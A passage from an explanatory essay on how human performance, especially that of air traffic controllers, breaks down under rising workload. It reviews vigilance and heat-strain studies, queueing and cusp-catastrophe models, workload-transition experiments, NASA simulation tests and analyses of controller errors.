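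Even there, the students were already well past any plateau of good performance. They missed almost half the targets at the slowest rate, probably because eight displays were too many to scan. Each set of numbers stayed up for 2.5 seconds, which a pilot study had found to be the minimum for checking all eight. The students reported more effort with more displays to watch, but the effort didn't restore their accuracy, so Szalma and Teo describe this part of the task as data-limited.

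The students adapted to faster event rates by answering faster. With eight displays, their typical response time fell from 2.05 seconds to 1.62, which resembles the shorter time per aircraft that Sperandio saw in controllers. Detection held nearly steady as the rate rose from 8 to 16 events a minute, but at 20, answering faster was no longer enough to maintain it. Szalma and Teo also measured how much work the students got through by dividing the number of correct detections by the total time spent responding. This measure increased until the rate reached about 16 events a minute and then declined, though the effect was small.

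The students' comfort did not decline before their performance did. With eight displays, rated workload was 52.6, 50.5 and 52.5 at the three slower rates, and it rose by less than four points, to 56.3, when detection nearly halved. The average distress rating fell slightly at that step, and the effort rating stayed at 66. Frustration rose from 48 to 59, but only at the rate where the students were already failing. A supervisor relying on workload ratings would have seen little change when detection fell.

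Szalma and Teo found partial support for the model. Over some ranges of lower demand, accuracy stayed fairly stable while workload rose. But they found no threshold marking the end of the comfort zone. Workload and distress rose gradually with the number of displays to watch, in line with Hockey's prediction of a graceful decline, and detection was already declining at the easiest settings. They rejected their hypothesis that workload and stress would rise at a lower level of demand than performance fell. They considered it unlikely that they had tested only loads beyond the comfort zone, since students with one display and the slowest rate detected 95 per cent of targets and reported low workload and distress.

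All the ratings came after a condition had ended, so the experiment can show whether workload rises at a lower load than the one at which performance fails, but not whether a student felt the strain minutes before starting to miss targets. A supervisor could use that kind of warning during a shift.

The design also confounds event rate with the proportion of targets. Every three-minute block contained ten targets whatever the rate, so targets made up about 42 per cent of events at 8 a minute and 17 per cent at 20. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so some of the apparent effect of speed could be due to rarity. Szalma and Teo chose this design because keeping the proportion constant would have changed the number of targets. They cite earlier work in which detection declined as the event rate rose, even with the proportion held constant.

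The steep fall in detection probably wasn't caused by targets becoming rarer. The proportion of targets fell most between 8 and 12 events a minute, from 42 per cent to 28, yet detection with eight displays fell by only four points over that range. Between 16 and 20 events a minute, the proportion fell only from 21 per cent to 17, but detection fell by 21 points.

### What an average hides

When people's performance breaks down abruptly at different loads, their average score declines gradually, but the spread of their scores can reveal the sudden drops. For example, ten people might each score 95 per cent until they reach their limit and 45 per cent from then on. The first might reach it at a load of 11, the next at 12, and so on up to 20.

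| Load | People past their limit | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 90 | 15 |
| 13 | 3 | 80 | 23 |
| 15 | 5 | 70 | 25 |
| 18 | 8 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 45 | 0 |

The average falls in a straight line, by five points at each step, because each step makes one more controller lose half of what she could do. Someone who planned staffing from this line would wrongly expect every controller to lose a little each time.

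A published table that includes the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores spread around the average, can help to distinguish sudden individual drops from a shared gradual decline, even without the individual records. When people drop suddenly at different loads, the standard deviation rises in the middle of the range, where some have dropped and others haven't, and falls again once everyone has. If all ten had declined together along the same gentle slope, it would have stayed near zero throughout.

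One of the journal's reviewers raised this with Szalma and Teo, because the gradual rise in workload could have come from people who each reached a sharp limit at a different point. They saw no such pattern in the individual data but left it open as a logical possibility. The spread in the detection scores is consistent with this. With eight displays, the standard deviation was 16, 15, 14 and 12 percentage points from the slowest rate to the fastest, never rising. The small spread at the fastest rate also suggests that the steep fall there affected most of the students. If half had still detected 49 per cent and the other half had dropped to 7, the average would again have been 28, but the standard deviation would have been about 21.

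A more basic limitation is that each student worked at only one rate. The fall in performance between 16 and 20 events a minute is therefore a difference between two groups of about 80 people, and the data can't show how sharply any one student's performance fell. The fall could also occur anywhere between those rates, and testing 17, 18 and 19 events a minute might have shown either a sudden drop or a short, gradual decline.

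### Where a particular person will fail

Later tests have mostly replaced task load with body heat, which researchers can measure in units that don't depend on the person's response. For example, *Modified Stroop task performance when wearing protective clothing in the heat* (2022) tested 17 men who walked on a treadmill in protective clothing for up to two hours. Every 30 minutes they took a Stroop test, naming the colour of a word's letters while ignoring the colour that the word spells. Based on the model, which many researchers call the maximum adaptability model, the experimenters expected performance to improve early, then plateau and then decline. They found that body temperature had no effect on performance up to 39°C.

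Doohan, Watzek and colleagues (2023), in *Does increased core temperature alter cognitive performance during exercise-induced heat strain?*, reviewed 31 studies of people exercising in the heat. Body temperature alone didn't predict cognitive performance. Performance was more likely to decline when several burdens combined, such as a raised temperature, dehydration and long exercise. This agrees with Hancock and Warm's view that demands combine, and means that no single temperature marks the point where performance breaks down. The studies averaged only about 16 participants, and all had a moderate risk of bias.

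Another review, *Shifting focus*, reports a pattern much like the one the treadmill experimenters had expected. Thinking improves as body temperature rises to about 38.5°C, then levels off, and declines above about 39°C. Performance on complex tasks declines first. The review calls this pattern an inverted U, but the level stretch before the decline makes it look at least as much like the extended-U.

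A defender of the model could reply that the 17 men on the treadmill were still on their plateau at 39°C. Nobody can refute this without a threshold measured beforehand, which leaves the extended-U open to the same complaint as the inverted U. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* judges it likely that soldiers in demanding simulations had exceeded their limits, given how intense and prolonged the stress was, but this is also an explanation after the event. Szalma and Teo raise the related problem of circularity. If researchers call a load excessive because people reacted strongly to it, they can't then use the excessive load to explain the reaction. The extended-U does have the advantage of predicting an order of failure, which Szalma and Teo could test without knowing where the thresholds were.

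They suggest changing the model in light of their results. The zones may vary in width from task to task and may shrink to nothing, speed and accuracy may need separate thresholds, and the plateau may consist of small rises and dips. Hancock and Warm had not claimed that the plateau was flat or that the gaps between thresholds were equal. But if the gap between discomfort and failure can shrink to nothing, discomfort may not warn of failure, and a supervisor would have to know for each kind of work whether it does.

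She would also have to know it for each person. The National Research Council recommended the model for testing new equipment, but cautioned that it "does not indicate where any individual will fail" under a given stress. The Council wanted research on how to recognise failure as it begins, and proposed sending each soldier's performance to the squad or platoon leader, who could then see who was becoming overloaded. In the model, people lose comfort first, then make errors, then physically collapse. A leader who watched only performance might learn in time that a soldier was about to collapse, but would learn of the first error only when the soldier made it.

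## Why performance can fall steeply and recover slowly

Hancock and Warm allowed that performance might drop abruptly at the edge of the plateau, but the extended-U doesn't explain why it would. Part of the cause may be how work arrives and piles up. Aircraft that the controller can't deal with at once have to wait, and they can become more trouble the longer they wait. Some psychologists have also proposed that people near their limit jump between coping and not coping, and have described the jump with the mathematics of buckling beams. The amount of warning before a drop differs between these mechanisms. In some cases performance also stays poor after the load has returned to a level that the controller handled well an hour earlier.

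### Queues grow before the limit

The controller in the ten-minute example could serve 25 aircraft in a window with her quickest method, which takes 24 seconds per aircraft. This assumes she always has an aircraft to work on. In practice, three pilots may call within ten seconds and then none for two minutes. The pilots who call together have to queue, and she can't save the quiet minutes for later.

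Queueing theory, a branch of mathematics that began with telephone exchanges, gives the average delay. Suppose the controller takes s seconds per aircraft on average and is busy for a share u of her time. A pilot who calls finds L aircraft ahead of him on average, including the one she is dealing with. They take Ls seconds and his own request takes another s, so his total time from call to completion is T = s + Ls. The average number of aircraft present equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one stays, so Ls equals the arrival rate times s times T. The arrival rate times s is u, which makes T = s + uT. Solving for T gives

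T = s / (1 − u)

The table below gives the delays at 24 seconds per aircraft. Its last column also uses the queueing theory result that individual times in such a queue are exponentially distributed around the average.

| Aircraft per 10 minutes | Share of time occupied | Average time from call to completion | Completed within 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60% | 60 seconds | 95% |
| 20 | 80% | 120 seconds | 78% |
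| 23 | 92% | 300 seconds | 45% |
| 24 | 96% | 600 seconds | 26% |

Average delay rises most steeply near the limit of 25 aircraft, but it starts rising well before then, which gives warning of the fall in performance. Going from 15 aircraft to 20 adds one minute, while going from 23 to 24 adds five. If good performance means completing each request within three minutes, the controller already fails one pilot in five at 20 aircraft, even though she is free 20 per cent of the time.

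The formula assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate and that service times vary widely, with many short ones and a few very long ones. It also assumes that one controller handles the calls one at a time and that no caller gives up or goes elsewhere. Real traffic is more orderly, partly because flow managers space it out. If every aircraft took exactly 24 seconds, the average time at 24 aircraft per window would be 312 seconds instead of 600. If the aircraft also arrived at even intervals, none would wait until there were 26 in a window, and performance would start to fall abruptly once traffic passed the limit. Irregularity therefore makes delays longer, but it also makes them begin earlier, which gives more warning.

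The averages also apply only once the queue has had time to settle. At 20 aircraft per window, the queue gets most of the way to its long-run length in a little over half an hour. At 24, it would take about 16 hours. A half-hour peak at 24 aircraft per window would therefore cause delays much shorter than ten minutes, and a supervisor who saw those delays might think the controller could handle that traffic all afternoon.

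Adaptation also hides delay. If the controller uses her full method, which takes 50 seconds per aircraft, the average delay reaches ten minutes at only 11 aircraft per window. If she then drops the extra service and spends 35 seconds on each aircraft, the average falls to about 98 seconds. Delay can build up and disappear like this each time she shortens her method. Once she has no quicker method left, the delay stays, but a supervisor who has seen it disappear twice has some reason to expect it to disappear again.

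### Late work costs more

When traffic eases to 15 aircraft per window, the controller has time for ten more, so she soon clears an ordinary queue. She recovers more slowly if aircraft that have waited take longer to handle. A conflict that she notices late can take several urgent instructions instead of one small speed change. Pilots who get no answer call again, which fills the frequency. In the fog at Barcelona, crews who had been delayed too long began to report fuel emergencies, which each need immediate attention.

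Suppose that whenever the controller begins a window with an aircraft left over from the previous one, every aircraft in the new window takes her 30 seconds instead of 24. Her capacity drops from 25 aircraft per window to 20. Before she falls behind, 22 aircraft take 528 seconds and leave her 72 to spare. Afterward, the same 22 take 660 seconds, 60 more than she has.

In the next example, traffic is steady at 22 aircraft per window, and in the first window a pilot with a radio problem takes up 90 seconds of the controller's time.

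| Window | New aircraft | Left over from before | Seconds per aircraft | Served | Left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0 | 24 | 21 | 1 |
| 2 | 22 | 1 | 30 | 20 | 3 |
| 3 | 22 | 3 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 22 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| 6 | 15 | 2 | 30 | 17 | 0 |
| 7 | 22 | 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |

If the radio problem had taken 60 seconds, she would have finished the first window on time. The extra half-minute leaves her behind for most of an hour. She recovers only because traffic drops to 15 aircraft per window. If it had dropped only to 20, she would have served as many aircraft as she received, and the backlog of seven would have remained. Traffic must fall below 20 before she can catch up, although she had been handling 22 comfortably.

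Engineers call this dependence on history hysteresis. A traffic jam, for example, can persist after the number of cars has fallen to a level at which traffic flowed freely earlier in the day. Similarly, a controller performs worse at a given load after an overload than before it, so a supervisor who knows only the current load can't tell what level of performance to expect.

Below 20 aircraft, the controller recovers from any slip, and above 25 she falls behind even without one. Between those loads, she serves every aircraft on time until an interruption lasts too long, so her results don't show how vulnerable she is. The longest interruption she can absorb shrinks as traffic grows, from 120 seconds at 20 aircraft to 72 seconds at 22 and 24 seconds at 24. To judge her margin, a supervisor would need to know how long she takes per aircraft, both when she is on time and when she is running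 late. Once she falls behind, the backlog grows slowly, by two aircraft every ten minutes, and sending three aircraft per window to another sector at any point would reverse it.

The jump from 24 to 30 seconds is an invented simplification, but the result doesn't depend on it. Suppose instead that each waiting aircraft adds one second to the time she needs for every other one. At 20 aircraft per window, she can then carry a backlog of up to six and still keep pace. At 22 she can carry three, and at 24 only one. Any larger backlog keeps growing even if traffic stays the same. So even when the time per aircraft rises gradually, there is a sharp threshold between recovering and falling further behind, and it takes a smaller backlog to cross it as load increases.

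### Two stable states

At 22 aircraft per window, this controller can be working with no backlog or with a growing one. The cusp catastrophe is a general mathematical description of systems that can settle into either of two states. It comes from catastrophe theory, in which the French mathematician René Thom classified the ways a smooth change in conditions can produce a sudden jump. A "catastrophe" here is a jump in either direction, not necessarily a disaster.

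*Cusp Catastrophe Models for Cognitive Workload and Fatigue* (Guastello, Boeh and colleagues, 2012) applies the cusp model to mental work by comparing a person to a beam under a weight. A stiff beam holds its shape as the weight grows and then snaps, whereas a flexible one keeps bending. The weight corresponds to load, and the stiffness to a person's lack of resilience or coping strategies. By this analogy, the performance of a controller with several methods in reserve would decline gradually as load rises, while that of a controller who knows only one way of working would hold steady and then drop suddenly.

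The cusp equation has three quantities. One is y, the behaviour that changes, which could be the time a pilot waits for a reply, measured on a scale where zero is a middling wait and negative values are prompt ones. The other two are a, the load, and b, the stiffness. The system is in equilibrium, meaning that y has no tendency to change, where

y³ − by − a = 0

If b is zero or negative, the equation has one solution for every load, and y rises smoothly as a rises. If b is positive, it has three solutions over a middle range of loads. With b = 3 and a = 0, for example, y can be −1.73, 0 or 1.73. The outer two solutions are stable and represent prompt and slow performance. The middle one is unstable, so the smallest push sends y towards one of the others.

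A jump happens where a stable state meets the balance point and both disappear. At that load the curve y³ − by − a touches zero without crossing it, so its slope, 3y² − b, is also zero. This gives y² = b/3. Putting that value back into the equilibrium equation gives

27a² = 4b³

With b = 3, if load rises slowly from a low level, replies stay prompt until a reaches 2, then suddenly become slow. If load then falls, replies stay slow until a reaches −2, then suddenly become prompt again.

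| Load (a) | Reply time (y) while load is rising | Reply time (y) while load is falling |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

For the outer states to be stable, y must move according to dy/dt = −(y³ − by − a). If y is 1.9 when the stable value is 1.73, the expression in brackets is positive, so the minus sign makes y fall back toward 1.73. Guastello and colleagues' paper prints the equation without the minus sign. Without it, a wait slightly longer than 1.73 would keep growing, and the only stable state would be the middle one, which contradicts the paper's account of two stable states.

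In theory, a cusp gives some warning before the jump. With b = 3, the reply time rises from −1.73 to −1.53 as the load goes from 0 to 1, and to −1.18 at a load of 1.9. It then jumps from −1 to 2 when the load reaches 2. In a busy control room, the small early rise could easily be mistaken for chance variation. A better sign is how quickly the controller recovers from small disturbances. In the equation, the speed of recovery is proportional to 3y² − b, which is 6 at a load of 0, about 4 at a load of 1 and only 1.2 at a load of 1.9. Shortly before the jump, she would therefore take about five times as long to recover from a minor interruption as she would at a load of 0. Someone would have to time her recoveries repeatedly while the load rose slowly, which would be impossible if a storm pushed the load from 1 to 3 within minutes.

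### The test with picture cards

Guastello and colleagues tested their model on 129 students, who played a memory game called I Spy in two sessions. In the first session, each student had 60 picture cards face up and drew riddles that each referred to four of them. The score was the number of pictures matched to riddles in 50 minutes. In the second session, most students played against an opponent with the cards face down, so they also had to remember where each picture was. Some would earn extra course credit for winning, and some had a limit of 90 seconds per turn. The students had also answered 19 questions about anxiety.

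The workload analysis covered the 98 students who had an opponent. Guastello and colleagues tried to predict how much each student's score changed between sessions, using the equation

z₂ − z₁ = β₀ + β₁z₁³ + β₂z₁² + β₃bz₁ + β₄a

where z₁ and z₂ are a student's rescaled scores in the two sessions and each β is a weight that they estimated from the data. Anxiety served as b, because they thought it could help people by making them vigilant or harm them by breaking their concentration. The offer of extra credit served as a. The cusp explained 53 per cent of the variance in the change. A linear model of the change with anxiety, incentive and time limit explained 5 per cent. Another linear model, which predicted the second score from the first score and the same three variables, explained 13 per cent. They concluded that the cusp was the more accurate model.

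The comparison is unfair to the linear models because the cusp equation contains the first score and the linear model of change leaves it out. The first score predicts the change even without a cusp, because a student who was lucky in the first session will probably do less well in the second. If the two sessions' scores had the same spread and were unrelated, each session would contribute half the variance of the change, so the first score alone would explain exactly half of it. The students' scores were only weakly related, with a weight of 0.13 for the first score in the second linear model. Much of the 53 per cent could therefore come from this effect.

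The 13 per cent isn't comparable either, because it is a share of the variance in the second score, not in the change. If the two scores were equally spread, the same linear model, with the same errors, would explain about half the variance in the change, close to what the cusp model explained. A fair test would add the first score to the linear model of change and check whether the cubic term, which makes two states possible, still improved the prediction.

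The load variable is also doubtful. Students who could win extra credit matched more pictures than those who couldn't, so the incentive seems more like motivation than extra traffic. The time limit, which resembles load more closely, didn't contribute separately to the cusp. The two sessions also can't show a jump, because nobody played at a series of rising loads. Guastello and colleagues inferred the two states from the shape of an equation fitted across different people, and the same statistical pattern could arise without any one person's performance jumping.

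Guastello and colleagues also tested a cusp for fatigue, using the change from the first ten minutes of the first session to the last ten. It explained 52 per cent of the variance, against 48 per cent for the linear model of change and 59 per cent for the linear model that included the first score. The students' average had risen from 13 matches to 59, and the researchers accept that learning outweighed any fatigue. In the fatigue fit, the cubic term had a positive weight, which describes a stable middle state between two unstable ones. A cusp with two stable states requires a negative weight, which the workload fit had. The experiment therefore shows that one can fit a cusp to scores like these, but it is weak evidence that people under load have two stable states.

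### When demand falls again

Hysteresis is easier to test than the cusp, because a researcher only has to change the demand and compare performance at the same demand before and after. Cumming and Croft did this in 1973 with a listening task whose difficulty rose and fell in cycles. People did worse while it was getting easier than while it was getting harder. Cumming and Croft suggested that people accept more errors when they can't keep up, and go on accepting them because they don't notice that the pressure has eased. Goldberg and Stewart tested this in 1980 by adding a visual cue that showed whether demand was rising or falling. Performance was still worse on the way down, so they proposed that rapid material had overloaded short-term memory. In 1986 Matthews used a task that put little strain on memory and found that performance stayed impaired for up to a minute after demand suddenly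 dropped. He thought people went on working in the hurried way that had suited the busier period.

*Effect of Workload History on Task Performance* (Cox-Fuenzalida) points out problems in all three studies. The first two did not train participants beforehand or measure their performance under steady conditions. Matthews did train his participants, but for 40 minutes on the same changing task, which may have tired them. He then compared them with people who had worked at a steady low demand throughout.

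In Cox-Fuenzalida's own experiment, 198 students listened to digits and pressed a key when they heard an odd, an even and another odd digit in a row. Digits came every 0.8 seconds at high demand and every 2 seconds at low demand. Each three-minute trial contained ten of these sequences at either speed. After 18 minutes of training, each student did the task at both speeds to provide a baseline. After a break, 104 students did nine minutes at high demand and then nine at low, and the other 94 did the reverse.

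When demand dropped, the students' accuracy fell below their low-demand baseline within the first three minutes and stayed below it for the full nine minutes. When demand rose, accuracy held for six minutes and fell only in the last three. Earlier studies had measured only 10 to 72 seconds after a change, too soon to detect that later decline. If the same happened in a control room, a supervisor who checked a controller five minutes after a surge in traffic would conclude too early that the controller was coping.

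Fatigue or boredom could produce a similar pattern, so Cox-Fuenzalida had another 37 students work for 18 minutes at a constant speed. Their performance didn't decline significantly. But with only 18 or 19 students at each speed, this check could have missed an effect as large as the one in the main experiment, which had about 100 students in each group. The errors also don't show why performance fell. Students who kept rushing after the pace slowed should have pressed the key too often, and exhausted students should have missed targets. After the drop in demand, students made both kinds of error. Cox-Fuenzalida favours exhaustion, arguing that some late but correct responses may have been counted as false alarms.

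Other experiments differ on the direction of the effect. In 1975 Krulewitz, Warm and Wohl found that people watching for rare signals improved when the pace slowed and got worse when it quickened. In *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking*, 20 participants handled four simulated cockpit tasks as demand went from low to high and back to low, and their performance showed significant hysteresis. In *Transitions Between Low and High Levels of Mental Workload*, Devlin, Moacdieh and colleagues found that performance improved where the exhaustion account predicts it would decline.

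Devlin and colleagues had 21 students watch video feeds from simulated drones for targets while they rerouted drones, fixed fuel leaks and answered messages. Three to five feeds were active at low demand and 13 to 16 at high demand. Some 15-minute runs kept demand constant, and others switched between the two levels five times, either gradually or suddenly. Averaged across the tasks, accuracy at high demand was 73 per cent in the constant run and about 82 per cent in the changing runs. At low demand it was 86 per cent in the constant run, 93 per cent in the gradual runs and 96 per cent in the sudden runs. The busy periods in the changing runs therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy in the quiet periods that followed. The result for speed was less clear, because the students responded more slowly to the video feeds in the quiet periods of the gradual runs than in the constant low run.

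Practice could explain much of the gain, because every student did the constant runs on the first day and the changing runs on the second. The busy periods in the changing runs lasted only two minutes, which may be too short to exhaust anyone, while those in Cox-Fuenzalida's experiment lasted nine. Moacdieh, Devlin and colleagues (2020) report no significant overall difference between sudden and gradual rises in demand in *Effects of Workload and Workload Transitions on Attention Allocation*. However, they seem to have studied the same 21 students, so the two papers count as one experiment.

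The closest test to a controller's job is a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center. Edwards, Gabets and colleagues, in *Task Demand Variation in Air Traffic Control*, had eight former controllers, each with more than 20 years' experience, guide aircraft towards Phoenix and deliver them at scheduled times. Each controller worked two 90-minute runs. Demand went from high to low to high in one run, and from low to high to low in the other. Each period of high or low demand lasted 20 minutes, with ten-minute transitions in between. The controllers rated their workload every three minutes, and the researchers measured how late each aircraft arrived. They chose delay because controllers usually protect safety, so efficiency tends to suffer first.

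| Run and period | Average workload rating | Average arrival delay |
|---|---|---|
| Low, first period | 2.78 | 10.5 seconds |
| High, second period | 4.06 | 9.9 seconds |
| Low, third period | 3.33 | 7.5 seconds |
| High, first period | 3.67 | 13.9 seconds |
| Low, second period | 2.87 | 7.7 seconds |
| High, third period | 3.85 | 1.7 seconds early |

In the run that began with light traffic, the controllers rated the last period as harder than the first, although the traffic was equivalent and arrivals were no later. The busy period thus affected their ratings while their results held up, as expected from Hockey's latent decrement. A supervisor who judged by delay alone would have thought they had fully recovered.

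The busy period may not have been the cause. In the other run, the controllers rated a quiet period straight after a busy one at 2.87, almost the same as the 2.78 for a quiet period at the start. The higher rating of 3.33 came an hour into a run, when they had been working longer and reported more fatigue. Edwards and colleagues suggest that starting with light traffic may have left the controllers less alert, which made the rest of the run feel harder. With eight participants and no run at constant demand, the study can't distinguish that explanation from tiredness. The same doubt applies to Rusitovic's evening peak, when he began to miss pilots' first calls.

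No controller broke down in the simulation, even in the busiest periods, so it measured recovery from hard work, not from overload. The average delays also obscure differences between controllers, as the spread between them roughly doubled in the last period of both runs. To find out whether controllers perform differently at the same traffic level when traffic is falling, researchers would have to raise traffic step by step until a controller fell behind, then lower it through the same steps and compare the results at each one. Each step would have to last long enough for any backlog to settle, which could take hours near the controller's limit.

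## What happens to air traffic controllers near their limit

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center have done the first half of that experiment. In *A Non-Linear Relationship Between Controller Workload, Task Load, and Traffic Density*, Lee, Mercer and colleagues describe what they call an informal "traffic load test", in which they added aircraft to a simulated sector until controllers declared the traffic unmanageable. Supervisors in a real control room try to keep controllers from reaching that point. The researchers didn't lower the traffic again within a run to see how the controllers recovered.

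### NASA's traffic load test

Two working controllers ran the same sector at the same time, each in a separate copy of the simulation. Two retired controllers acted as supervisors and handled traffic in the surrounding airspace. The controllers had advanced planning software, and every aircraft could receive route and speed changes as data messages, which take less work than spoken clearances. The aircraft counts therefore don't apply to an ordinary control room.

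Each run lasted 30 to 40 minutes. Traffic built up over the first 15 minutes and then stayed at its peak. Lee and colleagues prepared ten versions of the traffic for each of three high-altitude sectors near Dallas, with peaks two aircraft apart. After each run, the participants discussed how well the controllers had coped. If they agreed there was room for more traffic, the next run had four more aircraft. If they agreed the traffic had been unmanageable, it had two fewer. They continued until they had settled on a maximum for the sector.

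Before these runs, the researchers asked the participants what traffic they would consider unmanageable, and the answers agreed surprisingly well. They said traffic becomes unmanageable when the controller loses the picture. A controller who has the picture works to a plan and gives pilots a service, while one who has lost it can only react to conflicts as they appear. The participants thought safety was already compromised at that point, even if no two aircraft had come too close. One of them had lost the picture during training, and was startled to "see" an aircraft for the first time as it headed for another in the middle of his sector. The two happened to be at different altitudes.

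The participants also named signs that a controller is close to the maximum. She hands aircraft off late, has trouble finding flights when they check in, and reacts to events instead of planning for them. She doesn't know where the aircraft are, the situation startles her, and service to pilots "goes out the window". The supervisors said they also watch a controller's body language and speech. Participants warned that a controller near the maximum may feel fine, but one more problem, even a simple request for a new altitude, can put her "down the tubes". All of this came from discussion, and Lee and colleagues didn't check whether the signs appeared before the runs that became unmanageable.

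The table gives the average number of aircraft under control during the busiest ten minutes of each run.

| Sector | Moderate workload | Maximum | Unmanageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardmore | 17.2 | 19.9 | 22.7 |
| Wichita Falls | 15.0 | 14.7 | 18.7 |
| Amarillo | not run during the test | 21 | 23 |

Going from maximum to unmanageable took only two to four more aircraft, but this doesn't prove that workload jumps. At Ardmore, it took 2.7 more aircraft to get from moderate to maximum and 2.8 to get from maximum to unmanageable, as one would expect if strain rose linearly. Lee and colleagues accept that these counts don't directly demonstrate a non-linear relationship.

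At Wichita Falls, the maximum run had slightly fewer aircraft than the moderate one, but the controllers accepted four more handoffs and issued between 3 and 11 more clearances. They therefore had more to do without having more aircraft at once. Lee and colleagues don't fully explain the discrepancy, but it fits Rusitovic's complaint that traffic counts leave out much of what makes a sector hard.

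At Ardmore, one controller issued 22 clearances in the moderate run and 32 in the maximum run, and the other issued 32 and 40. Neither issued clearly more in the unmanageable run, although both had more aircraft. They may have been issuing as many as they could, but the other two sectors didn't show the same pattern.

In all three sectors, the second controller also monitored less in the unmanageable run than in the maximum run. He monitored by adjusting the labels beside aircraft as reminders, displaying their planned routes, and drawing rings around them to show the five-mile separation limit. Lee and colleagues suggest that he may have dropped low-priority tasks when he became too busy. This is some direct evidence that controllers cut back on checking under heavy load. But the first controller monitored far less than the second at every level of traffic, even though they generally agreed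 about the workload of each run. A supervisor would therefore need to know how much a controller usually monitors to interpret a drop.

The test is too small to establish a general limit. Only two controllers worked the traffic, and the group that judged it knew the purpose of the exercise and had already tried various traffic levels in training. The group judged workload and the controllers' picture of the traffic, and Lee and colleagues don't report how often aircraft lost separation. The test therefore shows where controllers perceived the limit, but they could have started making serious errors at a lower or higher level of traffic.

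### Whether workload climbs steeply

Lee and colleagues found better evidence of a bend in the relationship between traffic and workload in a June 2004 simulation, in which controllers rated their workload from 1 to 7 every five minutes. They plotted the ratings from four maximum-traffic runs against the number of aircraft in the Amarillo sector. Ratings were low up to 16 aircraft, then climbed quickly between 16 and 22. An S-shaped curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line or an exponential curve. Lee and colleagues suggest that controllers perceive workload as either low or high. They warn that extending a straight line from measurements in moderate traffic is likely to badly underestimate workload in heavy traffic.

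If workload has its own plateau, ratings give a supervisor less warning than they would if they climbed steadily. Up to 16 aircraft, they would be about as uninformative as the separation record. Participants in the load test put the maximum for Amarillo at 21 aircraft and judged 23 unmanageable. If both results hold for the same controller, her ratings would start to climb about five aircraft before she reached her maximum, which could make them quite useful above 16.

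In an experiment at the FAA, controllers' ratings of their workload rose in a straight line as traffic increased. Hah, Willems and Phillips, in *The Effect of Air Traffic Increase on Controller Workload*, had controllers work in pairs on a simulated sector with between 14 and 38 aircraft. The controllers in charge of the radar position rated their workload from 1 to 10 as they worked. Computer problems spoiled the data from two of the eight pairs. In the other six, the ratings rose by about 0.3 points for each extra aircraft, and a curve didn't fit significantly better. Hah and colleagues also point out that NASA's S-curve came from only three controllers, and that nobody had tested whether its advantage over the straight line could be due to chance.

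Their own data don't rule out a bend, though. Over the full range, the number of aircraft explained 52 per cent of the variance in the ratings, but up to 26 aircraft it explained only 3 per cent. A narrower range always lowers this figure, but by a rough calculation a steady rise of 0.3 points per aircraft should still have explained about a fifth of the variance. The ratings seem to have depended little on traffic up to 26 aircraft, with most of the rise coming above that number. But if so, a curve should have fitted the full range noticeably better than a line, and it didn't. The experiment can't settle the shape of the relationship, because it had only six pairs and they differed widely in how they used the scale.

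The differences between pairs matter more for warning of a breakdown. In three of the six pairs, the radar controller didn't rate his workload as high even when the sector held more than 30 aircraft and he was having difficulty controlling them. A supervisor who relied on those ratings would have seen no reason to help. These controllers may have lost track of how much they were missing or given up on part of the job, as in Hockey's disengaged mode, but the ratings can't confirm either explanation.

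### Errors in heavy and light traffic

In the NASA test, controllers lost the picture when traffic was heavy, but most real errors don't happen at peak traffic, which suggests that this is not their usual cause. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, cite three studies, from 1977, 1982 and 1990, that found more operational errors at low and moderate workload than at high workload. An operational error occurs when a controller allows aircraft closer together than the rules permit. The workload ratings behind such findings are crude. FAA investigators estimated the controller's workload after the event on a scale from 1 to 5, with no definition of what each number meant and little or no training in what to include.

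A 1993 study by Schroeder and Nye counted aircraft and compared the count with the average for each control centre. Controllers with more aircraft than usual were more likely to misuse the information on the radar display or make mistakes when recording flight data or handing over to a colleague. Coordination errors were associated with both unusually high and unusually low counts, while errors in communication with pilots were unrelated to the count. If this is right, traffic affects some kinds of error and not others, so a single total for all errors could hide a real effect.

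Endsley and Rodgers studied 14 errors from the Atlanta control centre in detail. FAA reports gave the number of aircraft in the sector for ten of them: 14, 12, 12, 10, 8, 7, 5, 5, 3 and 2. The controller with two aircraft misjudged how fast they were closing on each other. In five of the 14 errors, the controller's attention was clearly on other aircraft, and in four, the controller failed to foresee how aircraft would move. Investigators specifically cited high workload in only one.

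Endsley and Rodgers then replayed the ten minutes before each error to controllers from the same centre. Twenty controllers took part, and four watched each replay. The screen went blank two minutes before the error and again when it happened, and each time the viewers marked every aircraft they could remember on an empty map. The screen showed 12.9 aircraft on average, and viewers marked about two-thirds of them. Their recall declined quickly once there were more than eight to ten aircraft. But the number of aircraft made no significant difference to how well they identified pairs that were too close or soon would be. This suggests that they kept track of the most important information at the expense of the rest.

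The replays also suggest that ordinary errors happen with little warning. In ten of the 14, none of the four viewers identified the two aircraft two minutes before the error. Of the 12 original controllers whose awareness the reports recorded, eight didn't know they were making an error at the time. However, viewers have a harder task than working controllers because they haven't planned the traffic. In a 1991 study, trainees who were actively controlling simulated traffic reported aircraft positions with 86 per cent accuracy, so working controllers might have noticed more.

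Endsley and Rodgers also wrote the 1996 study that the National Research Council took as a sign that controllers make more errors at high workload. In their 1997 report, the viewers rated workload higher at the moment of the error than two minutes earlier, but the number of aircraft had not increased. Endsley and Rodgers acknowledge that the error itself may have raised the ratings. Their sample contained only errors, so it can't show how often controllers handled the same traffic without error.

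### Why collapse seldom reaches the records

Errors are so rare that they are difficult to relate to traffic. In 1993, American en route centres, which control aircraft between airports, recorded 430 operational errors while handling about 37 million aircraft, or one error for every 86,000. To find the effect of load, a researcher has to divide these few errors among levels of traffic and compare the number at each level with the hours controllers worked at that level.

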